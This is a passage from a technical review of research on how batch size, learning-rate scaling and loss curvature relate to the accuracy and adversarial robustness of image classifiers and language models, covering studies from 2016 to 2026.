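A small enough change to the image does not switch any ReLU on or off, so for such changes the scores are linear functions of the pixels. Batch normalization does not alter this, because after training it only scales and shifts its inputs by fixed amounts. Every ∇²s_k is therefore zero, the second term vanishes, and H_x = AᵀMA.

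Now choose any direction v in pixel space and let u = Av be the resulting rates of change of the scores. Then

vᵀH_x v = uᵀMu = Σ_k p_k u_k² − (Σ_k p_k u_k)².

The right-hand side is the variance of a quantity that equals u_k with probability p_k, so it cannot be negative. The loss therefore never curves downward in any direction as the image changes, which means that its Hessian with respect to the image is positive semidefinite. This holds "almost everywhere", meaning at all images except those that put some ReLU exactly at its switching point. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives an exact input Hessian from the same local linearity.

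H_x also has very few nonzero eigenvalues. Yao and colleagues give the number of classes as the upper limit, which is 10 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values. (Each row of M sums to zero, which lowers the limit to nine.) The loss around an image has no curvature in the remaining directions.

Yao and colleagues wanted this result because they had designed two attacks that multiply the input gradient by the inverse of H_x, and their method for computing this product requires that H_x have no negative eigenvalues. They hoped the attacks would find more damaging perturbations than the gradient alone, but the results were disappointing. H_x has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues out of 3,072, so it has no true inverse, and the researchers reported numerical problems. Against C3, a third CIFAR-10 network, the sign-based version of the attack reduced robust accuracy to 29.64%, while plain FGSM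 reduced it to 15.25%.

The theorem does not imply that the loss is convex in the input, as Yao and colleagues point out. For example, the function −max(0, x), which a ReLU followed by a negative weight computes, has a second derivative of zero on both sides of x = 0 but bends downward at 0. The theorem leaves out these bends, and without them a ReLU network would be a linear function. A NeurIPS referee raised this objection, added that the theorem follows from a simple fact about softmax, and asked for experiments with smooth activation functions. Yao and colleagues ran some, and the referee then judged the paper's results to be basically correct but still wanted more of those experiments in the main text.

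The entries of M vanish as the network becomes certain, which can make λ_x small. For example, a classifier with one pixel x and two classes that gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θx}) has input curvature θ²p(1 − p). At x = 1, this is 0.166 for θ = 5 and 0.0045 for θ = 10. Both classifiers choose the class by the sign of x, so an attacker has to lower x by 1 to reach either decision boundary. They are therefore equally robust, although their input curvatures differ 37-fold. In networks this confident on most images, λ_x may reflect certainty more than distance to the decision boundary.

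### One-step attacks

All the robust accuracies in the comparison of batch sizes come from FGSM. Yao and colleagues say that a ten-step version, FGSM-10, made no difference, but their adversarial training experiments give reason to doubt that it worked properly. Against the naturally trained C3, FGSM-10 was much stronger than one-step FGSM, cutting accuracy to 4.46% rather than 15.25%. On MNIST it was weaker, leaving the naturally trained M1 with 77.27% accuracy, compared with 60.37% under one step.

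Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, because the iterative attack is strictly more powerful and a worse result often means the implementation is wrong. They suggest plotting the success rate against the number of steps, and trying a smaller step size if the loss does not mostly rise from one step to the next. Yao and colleagues define FGSM-10 only as the FGSM step repeated ten times, with no separate step size, so a badly chosen step size is a plausible cause when FGSM-10 does worse. Agreement between FGSM and FGSM-10 is therefore not very reassuring.

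A stronger attack would probably narrow the gap between batch sizes, at least in percentage points. C1's robust accuracy at B = 2,048 is already 3.77% and can't fall much further, while the 30.38% at B = 16 is only an upper bound. A ten-step attack cut C3's robust accuracy to about 29% of its one-step value. If it did the same to both versions of C1, the gap would shrink from 26.6 points to about 8. The small-batch network would still be more robust, but both would be easy to fool.

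### Adversarial training and weight curvature

Yao and colleagues next held the batch size fixed and tested how adversarial training changes λ_θ. They first trained C3 on unaltered images for 100 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and halving it every five epochs. They then trained it for ten more epochs on adversarial examples, with the learning rate reset to 0.01, producing a separate network for each of five attacks.

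Training on FGSM examples raised C3's robust accuracy under FGSM from 15.25% to 63.05% and lowered its clean accuracy from 79.46% to 71.82%. It also made the top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian noticeably smaller, as it did on MNIST. In other runs, the researchers found that adversarial training from the beginning steered large-batch networks towards flatter regions. They therefore describe adversarial training as the opposite of large-batch training.

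Adversarial training also improved clean accuracy at very large batches. With the whole CIFAR-10 training set as one batch, C1 reached 55.23% with natural training and 71.16% with adversarial training. At B = 8,000 the gain was about half a point, from 75.59% to 76.12%. Yao and colleagues called these results preliminary. Raising the learning rate by the linear scaling rule did not help at any of the four batch sizes they tried.

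The experiment on C3 did not control for a change in learning rate. By the end of natural training, the rate had been halved 19 times, to about 0.00000002, and adversarial training then began at 0.01. None of the networks in the comparison got ten extra epochs at the higher rate on unaltered images, so some of the fall in λ_θ could come from the jump in learning rate rather than the adversarial examples.

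Later work mostly reports that adversarial training makes the loss sharper. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, found sharper minima as they increased the ε used in training. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, found that the Hessian eigenvalues keep growing as adversarial training continues, and connected this growth to the late decline in robust accuracy on test images. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) gives a mathematical argument that, in this simplest kind of classifier, adversarial perturbations sharpen the loss much more than random noise of similar size does.

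These findings need not contradict the 2018 result, because they concern a different loss. Yao and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on unaltered images. Liu and colleagues, and Xu and Zhang, measured the curvature of the adversarial loss, which is the highest loss within ε of each image. The adversarial loss has an extra source of sharpness, because a small change in the weights can change which perturbation produces the highest loss.

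Liu and colleagues give an example with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^{θx}). The attacker increases the loss most by raising x to 1 + ε when θ is positive and lowering it to 1 − ε when θ is negative. The slope of the adversarial loss at θ = 0 therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. At ε = 0.6 it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and at ε = 1.2 from −0.1 to 1.1. The loss on the unaltered input has no such jump in slope. An adversarially trained network can therefore be at a flat point of the ordinary loss and a sharp point of the adversarial loss, so the claim that adversarial training "finds flat minima" is ambiguous unless the loss is specified.

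### Enlarging the batch as the curvature falls

The same group turned these observations into a training method in *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018). The method starts with a small batch, whose noise should keep the weights out of sharp regions, and enlarges it once the loss around the weights is flat. After each epoch it estimates λ_θ, which takes about ten Hessian-vector products. It doubles the batch size B if λ_θ has dropped below half its reference value or if ten checks have passed without an increase in B.

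They call this method ABS, for adaptive batch size. A variant called ABSA adds adversarial training to favour flat regions. It initially replaces 20% of the inputs with FGSM examples at ε = 0.005, and halves that share whenever the batch doubles. Both methods double the learning rate along with the batch, keeping η/B constant at each increase to hold the noise level steady. The 2018 comparison of batch sizes had not kept this ratio constant.

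The results below are for ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation.

| Method | Largest batch | Clean accuracy | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch | 128 | 83.05% | 35,156 |
| Fixed batch | 16,000 | 67.88% | 281 |
| Enlarging the batch where others cut the learning rate | 16,000 | 84.00% | 14,383 |
| ABS | 16,000 | 83.50% | 5,739 |
| ABSA | 16,000 | 84.24% | 5,357 |

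ABS and ABSA match or beat the small-batch accuracy with less than a sixth of the updates. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, an 18-layer residual network reached 70.46% accuracy with 450,000 updates at B = 256, and 70.24% with 66,393 updates under ABSA. Total training time fell from about 125,000 seconds to 29,500, of which the Hessian computations took 9.3%.

It is less clear how much the adversarial examples help. ABS, which does not use them, recovers all the accuracy that ResNet20 lost at the fixed batch size of 16,000. Adding them gained 1.6 points on a wider residual network at the same maximum batch size, but nothing on SqueezeNext, a compact network, at a maximum of 16,384. Yao and colleagues report only clean accuracy for these networks. They did not measure whether adversarial training improved resistance to attack at large batch sizes, the most obvious benefit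 it might have brought.

The curvature check may also contribute less than the method's name suggests. If λ_θ never triggered an increase and the batch doubled every ten epochs from 128, it would reach the 16,000 limit after 70 of the 90 epochs, and the run would take about 7,800 updates. ABS took 5,739 updates and small-batch training took 35,156, so doubling on schedule would account for most of the reduction.

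## Rescaled learning rates, warmup and separate tuning

The 2016 and 2018 studies changed the batch size but apparently not the learning rate. Shallue and colleagues state that Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. In 2017, two other groups raised the learning rate along with the batch size, made a few other adjustments, and found that large-batch networks could be about as accurate as small-batch ones.

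### One large step in place of k small ones

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, wanted to spread the training of an image classifier over 256 processors without losing accuracy. They justified the linear scaling rule by comparing two ways to process the same kB examples. The first way makes k updates with batch size B and learning rate η. Starting from weights θ₀, these lead to

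θ_k = θ₀ − (η/B) · Σⱼ Σᵢ ∇L(θⱼ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where j runs over the k batches and i over the examples in batch j. The second way makes one update with all kB examples and some other learning rate η′:

θ′ = θ₀ − (η′/(kB)) · Σⱼ Σᵢ ∇L(θ₀, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The two sums differ only in the weights at which the gradients are computed. If the gradients hardly change over the k small updates, the sums are about equal, and the end points match when η′ = kη. This rule keeps η/B constant, so it also preserves the noise that builds up over a given distance.

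A loss with one weight shows when the approximation fails. If the loss is ½λθ², each small update multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The table gives the factor by which θ changes for k = 32.

| ηλ | After 32 small updates | After one large update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 0.05 | 0.194 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | −2.2 |

In the first row, the gradient barely changes, so the two methods give nearly the same result. In the last row, the small updates bring the weight almost to the minimum at zero, while the large update overshoots and leaves it on the other side, more than twice as far from zero as it started. Repeating the large update moves the weight even farther away.

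Goyal and colleagues say the gradient will clearly change too much both at the start of training, when the network changes quickly, and with a very large batch, because k cannot grow without limit.

### Gradual warmup on ImageNet

Warmup is meant for the first of these situations. Goyal and colleagues tried two versions at a batch size of 8,192, for which the rule prescribes a learning rate of 3.2. Constant warmup holds the rate at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumps to 3.2. Gradual warmup also starts at 0.1 but adds the same small amount at every update, reaching 3.2 after five epochs. (Later work connects the benefit to curvature, which limits how large a learning rate the network can tolerate.)

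Every run trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 90 epochs, which is about 450,000 updates at a batch size of B = 256 and 14,000 at B = 8,192. The errors were measured on images not used in training and averaged over five runs.

| B | Learning rate | Warmup | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |
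| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root scaling) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | constant | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | gradual | 23.74% |

With linear scaling and gradual warmup, the large-batch error came within 0.14 points of the small-batch error, about the size of the variation between runs. Constant warmup gave a higher error than no warmup, because the training error spiked when the learning rate jumped. Training took one hour on 256 processors, compared with 29 hours on eight.

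Leaving the learning rate unchanged added 18 points to the error, but that run is a poor guide to how well large-batch networks generalize because it probably had not finished learning. It made 1/32 as many updates at the same learning rate. The run without warmup is more informative. Its test error was about 1.2 points above the baseline and its training error about 2.1 points above, so the network also fit the training images less well. Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches mainly make optimization harder, at least on ImageNet, and do not inherently harm generalization.

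This does not directly refute Keskar and colleagues' 2016 study, in which large-batch networks fit the training data well but did worse on new data. Goyal's group may have solved a different problem.

Besides using the rule and the warmup, Goyal and colleagues normalized over 32 images at every batch size. Batch normalization makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in its group, so changing the group size changes the loss that training minimises. They also initialized a scaling factor at the end of each residual block to zero, so that each block starts by passing its input through. This initialization lowered the error by 0.37 points at B = 8,192 and by 0.24 points at B = 256.

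Linear scaling also largely removes a problem with weight decay. Li and colleagues had found that unequal shrinkage of the weights could reverse a comparison of sharpness. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, so with linear scaling one large-batch update shrinks them 32 times as much as one small-batch update, and the total shrinkage per epoch is about the same for both batch sizes.

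The rule held from B = 64 to B = 8,192. Above that the error began to rise, and beyond 65,536 training diverged. A deeper network, ResNet-101, already had a gap of 0.28 points at 8,192. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet is hard to scale past a batch of about 2,000 because training diverges at the larger learning rates. It also reports that the rule works much better in networks with batch normalization.

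### The rule applied to the 2018 network

Yao and colleagues tried linear scaling on C1, the small CIFAR-10 network from their main comparison, at four very large batch sizes.

| B | Clean accuracy, baseline | Clean accuracy, scaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 75.59% | 75.2% |
| 10,000 | 75.61% | 10% |
| 25,000 | 70.23% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 55.23% | 10% |

A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores exactly 10%, so training almost certainly diverged in the last three cases. The prescribed learning rate is only 25% higher at B = 10,000 than at B = 8,000, which suggests the run at 8,000 was already close to diverging.

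Yao and colleagues cite the scaling method of Goyal and colleagues but do not mention warmup or report the learning rates or the batch size from which they scaled, so it is unclear whether they followed the whole method. Warmup might not have helped these runs anyway, because five epochs of CIFAR-10 at B = 10,000 are only 25 updates, compared with about 780 in the ImageNet experiment. A batch of 10,000 is also a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas 8,192 images are 0.6% of ImageNet. At B = 50,000 each batch contains the whole training set, so there is no sampling noise, and changing the learning rate cannot restore it.

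These runs therefore provide little evidence about the link between batch size and vulnerability. The comparison of robust accuracy covered batch sizes from 16 to 2,048, where linear scaling is much more likely to work. Yao and colleagues report no runs with rescaled learning rates in that range, and they report only clean accuracy for the runs above.

### Square-root scaling and more updates

Hoffer and colleagues instead held constant the variance of the noise that one update adds to the weights. This variance is η²σ²/B, so the learning rate η must grow with the square root of B. Increasing B from 128 to 4,096 raises η 5.7-fold under this rule and 32-fold under the linear one. Square-root scaling therefore reduces η/B, here by a factor of 5.7.

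A higher learning rate also lengthens the average step, but they found that this average was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part of the step. On CIFAR-10, linear scaling worked less well for them than square-root scaling, though it had clearly done better on ImageNet. They didn't use warmup, but they limited the size of the gradients in the first few updates to prevent divergence, which they think has a similar effect.

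They also tried restoring the noise without changing the learning rate, by multiplying each example's gradient by a random number with an average of 1 and a variance proportional to the batch size. In a comparison at B = 2,048, this worked about as well as square-root scaling. This suggests that the higher learning rate had helped by adding noise, and that longer steps were not essential.

Their second adjustment, ghost batch normalization, splits the large batch into groups of 128 and normalizes each group separately during training. It serves the same purpose as the groups of 32 in the ImageNet recipe. Shallue and colleagues presume that the 2016 study normalized over each full batch, which would mean its small-batch and large-batch networks were minimizing slightly different losses.

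The third adjustment was to stretch the whole training schedule so that the large-batch network made as many updates as the small-batch one. Hoffer and colleagues applied the three changes one after another to six networks, including three designs from the 2016 study. The large batch size was always 4,096, and the small batch size was 128 for every network except the wide residual network, which used 256.

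| Network | Small batch | Large batch | + learning rate | + ghost normalization | + more updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (MNIST) | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1 of 2016 (CIFAR-10) | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet44 (CIFAR-10) | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG (CIFAR-10) | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3 of 2016 (CIFAR-100) | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
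| Wide residual network (CIFAR-100) | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The higher learning rate alone recovered roughly half the gap on four of the six networks. Ghost normalization mattered a lot for VGG and the two residual networks and hardly at all for the others. With the additional updates, the large-batch network did better than the small-batch one in five cases and fell 0.13 points short in the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from too few updates, not from the batch size itself.

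In the last column, however, the large-batch networks trained for 32 times as many epochs as the small-batch ones (16 times for the wide residual network), to keep the number of updates the same. The small-batch networks might also have improved with longer training, since the same study found that accuracy can keep improving through a long phase at a high learning rate, even while the validation error appears to have stalled. The results still show that a network trained with a batch of 4,096 can reach the accuracy that small batches usually give, even when η/B stays well below its small-batch value.

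On C1, differences in the rest of the training setup mattered more than a 16-fold difference in batch size. Hoffer and colleagues, using SGD with momentum, reached 83.95% at B = 4,096 without any adjustment. Keskar and colleagues, using Adam, had reached 80.04% with the same network design at B = 256.

### Tuning every batch size separately

Both 2017 groups fixed a rule for the learning rate in advance, whereas Shallue and colleagues at Google searched for good settings at every batch size. They trained 168,160 networks on 35 workloads, each a combination of a network, a data set and a training algorithm. The data sets ranged from MNIST to a collection of about 26 billion sentences from the web.

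For each workload, they chose a goal error on held-out data and counted the updates needed to reach it. At each batch size, they sampled combinations of learning rate, momentum and, where they used one, the learning rate decay schedule. They usually ran 100 combinations, not counting those that diverged, and kept the one that reached the goal in the fewest updates. If the best combination was near the edge of the search range, or if no run reached the goal, they searched again over a new range.

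A good standard for a tuned comparison is to give every batch size B its own search, with the same number of trials, over each setting whose best value may depend on B. The best values must lie inside the range searched, and the researchers must state how long each run may last.

None of the earlier studies meets the standard. The best learning rate in the Google experiments usually rose with the batch size, but it did not consistently follow the linear or the square-root rule, and in some workloads it fell at larger batches. A study that tunes at one batch size and applies a rule to the rest therefore favours that batch size and those close to it. In the 2017 experiments, the tuned batch size was the small one. Goyal and colleagues checked their rule by halving and doubling the learning rate at B = 8,192, and 3.2 was the best of the three values, but they deliberately kept the other settings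 unchanged.

Shallue and colleagues found the same three regimes in every workload. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed, which they call perfect scaling. Further doublings reduce the number by less, and eventually not at all. Perfect scaling ended at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, depending on the workload, and the largest useful batch size ranged from about 512 to 65,536.

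Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, repeated the protocol on three small image data sets and saw the same pattern. They also derived a formula for it from a standard bound on how fast SGD converges. If the bound is tight, the number of updates K needed to reach a goal is approximately

K ≈ c₁/B + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the workload and the goal. The first term comes from gradient noise, which a larger batch reduces. The second is the number of updates needed even without noise. As an illustration, take c₁ = 640,000 and c₂ = 1,000.

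| B | Updates needed | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11,000 | 704,000 |
| 128 | 6,000 | 768,000 |
| 640 | 2,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 6,400 | 1,100 | 7,040,000 |
| 64,000 | 1,010 | 64,640,000 |

Going from 64 to 128 nearly halves the updates, while going from 6,400 to 64,000 saves only 90.

### Why epochs and updates give opposite verdicts

The formula also explains why studies with different limits on training length disagree. As the batch size rises, the number of examples processed, K · B = c₁ + c₂B, rises, while the number of updates, K, falls. If every run in the illustration is limited to 1,280,000 examples, which is a fixed number of epochs, only batches of up to 640 reach the goal. If the limit is 2,000 updates instead, the goal is reached only with batches of 640 or more.

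Shallue and colleagues measured this reversal. Small batches had lower error at a fixed number of epochs, and large batches did at a fixed number of updates. The ImageNet experiment fixed the epochs at 90, so the rise in error above B = 8,192 may mean only that 90 epochs were no longer enough. Hoffer and colleagues fixed the number of updates in their final comparison, which favours the large batch.

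The training algorithm can change the batch size at which results start to look worse. Masters and Luschi reported in 2018 that, with epochs fixed, the accuracy of a small residual network on CIFAR-10 declined once the batch size exceeded 16. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that perfect scaling ended at 16 under plain SGD, but found that it continued to 256 with Nesterov momentum.

In their main comparisons, the 2016 and 2018 studies instead used the training loss to decide when to stop. In principle this is fairer, but Shallue and colleagues found that results take a very long time to settle. On MNIST and a similar data set of clothing pictures, small batches needed millions of updates and large ones thousands of epochs. After that, the remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be due to chance. For a language model, performance did not level off in any practical amount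 of time, and the runs with the most computation had the lowest error.

They found no evidence that larger batches degrade performance on new data, but they did find that large batches may need extra regularization to avoid overfitting. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could not reach 25% error at batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batches and had no noticeable effect at small ones. This fits the idea that small-batch noise limits overfitting and that other methods can do the same.

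Two substitutes, adding Gaussian noise to the gradients and penalizing large weights more strongly, did not help Shallue and colleagues at large batches. Hoffer and colleagues suggest a possible reason the Gaussian noise failed. Unlike other kinds of noise, their random multipliers reproduce how sampling noise is distributed across the weights, and the other kinds they considered did not narrow their gap.

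The Google protocol has weaknesses that its designers acknowledge. They chose the search ranges by hand, and large batches more often got a second search. Small batches were tested more often, so they had more chances to record a low validation error by luck. The study also reports the best of many runs, so a batch size that succeeds in one run out of 100 looks as good as one that succeeds in all of them.

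### Small batches in language models

Recent work on language models makes that last weakness more important. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. For Adam, they searched jointly over the learning rate and the two decay rates, β₁ and β₂, which control how quickly Adam discounts past gradients and their squares.

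Small batches were much less sensitive to the choice of settings. At a batch size of 1, nearly every learning rate and decay rate in the search gave close to the lowest loss, whereas at large batch sizes the loss rose steeply away from the best values. A larger model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, reached a similar lowest loss at batch sizes of 1 and 512, but the range of good settings was much wider at 1. Marek and colleagues suspect that large batches are more sensitive because they need large steps, which rely on the gradient staying accurate further from the current weights.

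The ImageNet experiment shows a milder version of this. Halving the learning rate raised the error by 0.32 points at B = 256 and by 0.53 points at B = 8,192. Doubling it raised the error by 0.08 and 0.31 points, respectively. If the same holds for the small image classifiers of 2016 and 2018, using one learning rate at every batch size would have hurt the large-batch networks most.

The tolerance depends partly on the budget, though. Marek and colleagues gave every batch size the same number of tokens, and so the same number of epochs. Shallue and colleagues had also found that the range of good settings shrinks as batch size increases when epochs are limited, but they found that it grows when updates are limited instead.

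Poor tuning can also make small batches look bad. At the common setting of β₂ = 0.95, a past gradient's weight in Adam's average of squared gradients halves about every 13.5 updates. This half-life covers about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of B = 512, but fewer than 14 at B = 1. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from B to B*, they raise β₂ to the power B*/B, so 0.95 at B = 512 becomes 0.9999 at B = 1. They repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256 with β₂ fixed at 0.95. With β₂ rescaled, all four did about equally well.

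This advice has exceptions. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the Prodigy optimizer diverged at a small batch size when β₂ was raised from 0.999 to 0.9999, though a standard correction fixed the problem. Marek and colleagues also found that plain SGD at a batch size of 1 matched a standard Adam setup at 512 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But they tried four learning rates for SGD and left Adam at its published defaults, so this was not a tuned comparison. When they tuned the learning rates on GPT-2, SGD did slightly worse. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) still finds Adam ahead at batch sizes of 1 and 4 after tuning both optimizers on human genome data.

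Like the Google study, the language-model results don't support a universal learning-rate rule. Marek and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose about threefold as the batch grew from 1 to 1,024, whereas the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, for batches between 256,000 and 2 million tokens, the best learning rate grew in proportion to B^0.558, slightly faster than the square root. When the learning rate was tuned at each batch size, the lowest losses differed by at most 0.004.

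The trade-off between updates and examples may also need revision. Under the formula of Lee and colleagues, the smallest batch always needs the fewest examples. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the established theory does not fit the learning-rate schedule now common in language-model training, which raises the rate, holds it steady and lowers it at the end. In its analysis, each target loss has a minimum batch size that can reach it and an optimal batch size that reaches it with the fewest tokens.

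### When the training data repeat

Most language models are trained on each text about once, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on the same 50,000 images many times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) came closer to the CIFAR-10 setting by training language models repeatedly on one billion tokens. She tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs at each batch size, and her results are the best evidence that a disadvantage of large batches can remain after tuning.

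| Model size (parameters) | Lowest validation loss, B = 64 | Lowest validation loss, B = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.977 | 3.124 |

A shortage of updates does not explain the gap in the largest model. The training loss at B = 512 started higher than at B = 64 but later fell below it, while the validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose. Keskar and colleagues had described the same pattern of good fit and poor generalization. Smaller batches were not always better, though, since at B = 16 the network also fitted the training text more closely than at B = 64 and did worse on new text.

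Other protections against overfitting closed part of the gap. Min cut the documents into new sequences at every epoch, used one token embedding table for both input and output, and applied weight decay to that table. For the largest model, the gap between the two batch sizes shrank from 0.147 to 0.084. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128. Min also tried to imitate small-batch noise at large batch sizes, but found no clear or consistent gain.

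These results are consistent with the conclusion of Shallue and colleagues if sufficient regularization can repair any harm that large batches do. But nobody knows in advance what regularization will be sufficient, and the number of settings to search keeps growing. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) adds another, β₁. On a small text collection, where the model eventually overfits, the effect of β₁ on the best validation result largely reversed between small and large batches. Marek and colleagues had found that β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size, but they trained on a limited number of tokens and stopped far from convergence.

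### Tuned for accuracy, untested for robustness

Goyal et al., Hoffer et al., Shallue et al. and Marek et al. all measured error, accuracy or loss on unaltered data, but none measured adversarial robustness. Their results cannot show whether large-batch networks are easier to fool, because clean accuracy can stay the same while robust accuracy collapses, as happened with C1 in the 2018 comparison.

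Tuning for clean accuracy may not determine how noisy the training is. At B = 256 on ImageNet, learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave errors of 23.60% and 23.68%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, although η/B differed by a factor of two. Marek and colleagues found that almost any learning rate they tried worked at a batch size of 1. A search for the lowest validation error chooses among such settings more or less by chance. If robust accuracy depends on η/B, two equally well-tuned networks could differ in robustness. A fair test would then need to attack networks trained across the whole range of good learning rates at each batch size.

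## The 2018 networks retrained with the learning rate scaled to the batch

The 2018 comparison used the same initial learning rate η for every batch size B, so η/B fell as the batch grew. Kamath and colleagues retrained two of those networks, raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. They presented their first results at a workshop in 2019 and gave a longer account in *How do SGD hyperparameters in natural training affect adversarial robustness?* (2020).

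### Three ways to set the learning rate

Every run lasted 100 epochs and used only natural training. The main experiments compared three settings.

| Setting | Learning rate | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.01 at every batch size | 0 |
| Constant ratio | 0.00015625 × B | 0 |
| 2018 schedule | 0.01, halved every five epochs | 0.9 |

The constant ratio of learning rate to batch size is 0.01/64, so the first two settings are identical at B = 64. At B = 2,048, the largest batch in the 2018 table, this ratio gives a learning rate of 0.32. Neither of the first two settings used weight decay or changed the learning rate during a run.

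Kamath and colleagues took M1 and C1 from the 2018 study and added StdCNN, a network with four small convolutional layers, and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. They trained M1 and StdCNN on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with small greyscale images of clothing, using 55,000 training images from each. They trained C1 and ResNet18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with random crops and flips. They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, apparently using 40 steps for PGD, at ε = 0.3 on the two greyscale data sets and ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

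### Flat lines at a constant ratio

With the 2018 schedule, clean and robust accuracy fell and λ_θ rose as the batch grew, as they had in 2018. Clean accuracy and λ_θ were close to the published values, but robust accuracy was not. On MNIST, one likely reason is that the attack was larger. Kamath and colleagues describe their ε = 0.3 as the 2018 value, but the 2018 results for M1 only go up to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the ε was the same, but the training set was a fifth smaller.

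When the ratio of learning rate to batch size was held constant, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and λ_θ barely changed with batch size in any of the networks. Robust accuracy stayed level under both FGSM and PGD. The PGD result removes one concern about the 2018 result, which relied on a one-step attack.

At any batch size well above 64, the fixed-rate and constant-ratio networks differ only in their learning rate. Where robust accuracy had fallen at the fixed rate, the higher rate restored it. So a large batch alone does not make these networks more vulnerable than their small-batch versions.

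Kamath and colleagues give their results almost entirely in plots and mention no repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how much variation "very little" allows. The networks are small by current standards. They were trained without warmup, and the learning rate was not tuned separately for each batch size. Both omissions would probably hurt the large-batch networks most, so they do not explain why those networks did as well as the others. More seriously, the study tried only one ratio of learning rate to batch size. The results show that batch size hardly matters at that ratio, but they provide much less evidence about which ratio is best for robustness.

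### The theory behind the constant ratio

Kamath and colleagues took the idea of a constant ratio from Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, who had proposed in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* that η/B, and not B alone, controls where training ends. They describe SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which is an equation for something that drifts in a definite direction while random noise shakes it:

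dθ = −g(θ) dt + √(η/B) · R(θ) dW.

Here g is the gradient over the whole training set, R describes how the sampling noise is spread across the weights, and dW is a random increment whose variance equals the time step dt. Over a step of dt = η, the drift moves the weights by −ηg, and the noise has size √(η/B) · √η = η/√B. An SGD update has the same drift and noise, so each update advances the equation by a time η.

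Batch size appears in this equation only through η/B, so two runs with the same ratio approximate the same process in steps of different lengths. They also cover the same amount of time per epoch, because multiplying both B and η by 32 makes each step 32 times as long and leaves 1/32 as many steps. The equation thus predicts the flat lines that Kamath and colleagues found.

A second argument links the ratio to curvature. Suppose the weights have settled near a minimum with zero loss, where the loss is ½ Σ λᵢzᵢ² and zᵢ is the displacement along the Hessian's i-th eigenvector. Suppose also that the gradient noise has the same pattern as the Hessian, so that its variance along direction i is proportional to λᵢ. Noise then adds variance (η/B)λᵢ per unit of time, while the slope of the loss removes variance at the rate 2λᵢ times the variance already there. The two balance when the variance of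 zᵢ is η/(2B), whatever the curvature. The average loss is therefore

½ Σ λᵢ · η/(2B) = (η/4B) · Σ λᵢ.

At a loss of 0.001 and a ratio of 0.00015625, the eigenvalues must add up to 25.6. For B = 2,048 at the fixed rate, the ratio is 32 times lower, so at the same loss they must add up to 819. Among networks with the same training loss, those with less noise should therefore be sharper. The 2018 table shows this pattern, but it gives the largest eigenvalue rather than the sum. The formula would also no longer apply if the learning rate had decayed almost to zero by the end of training.

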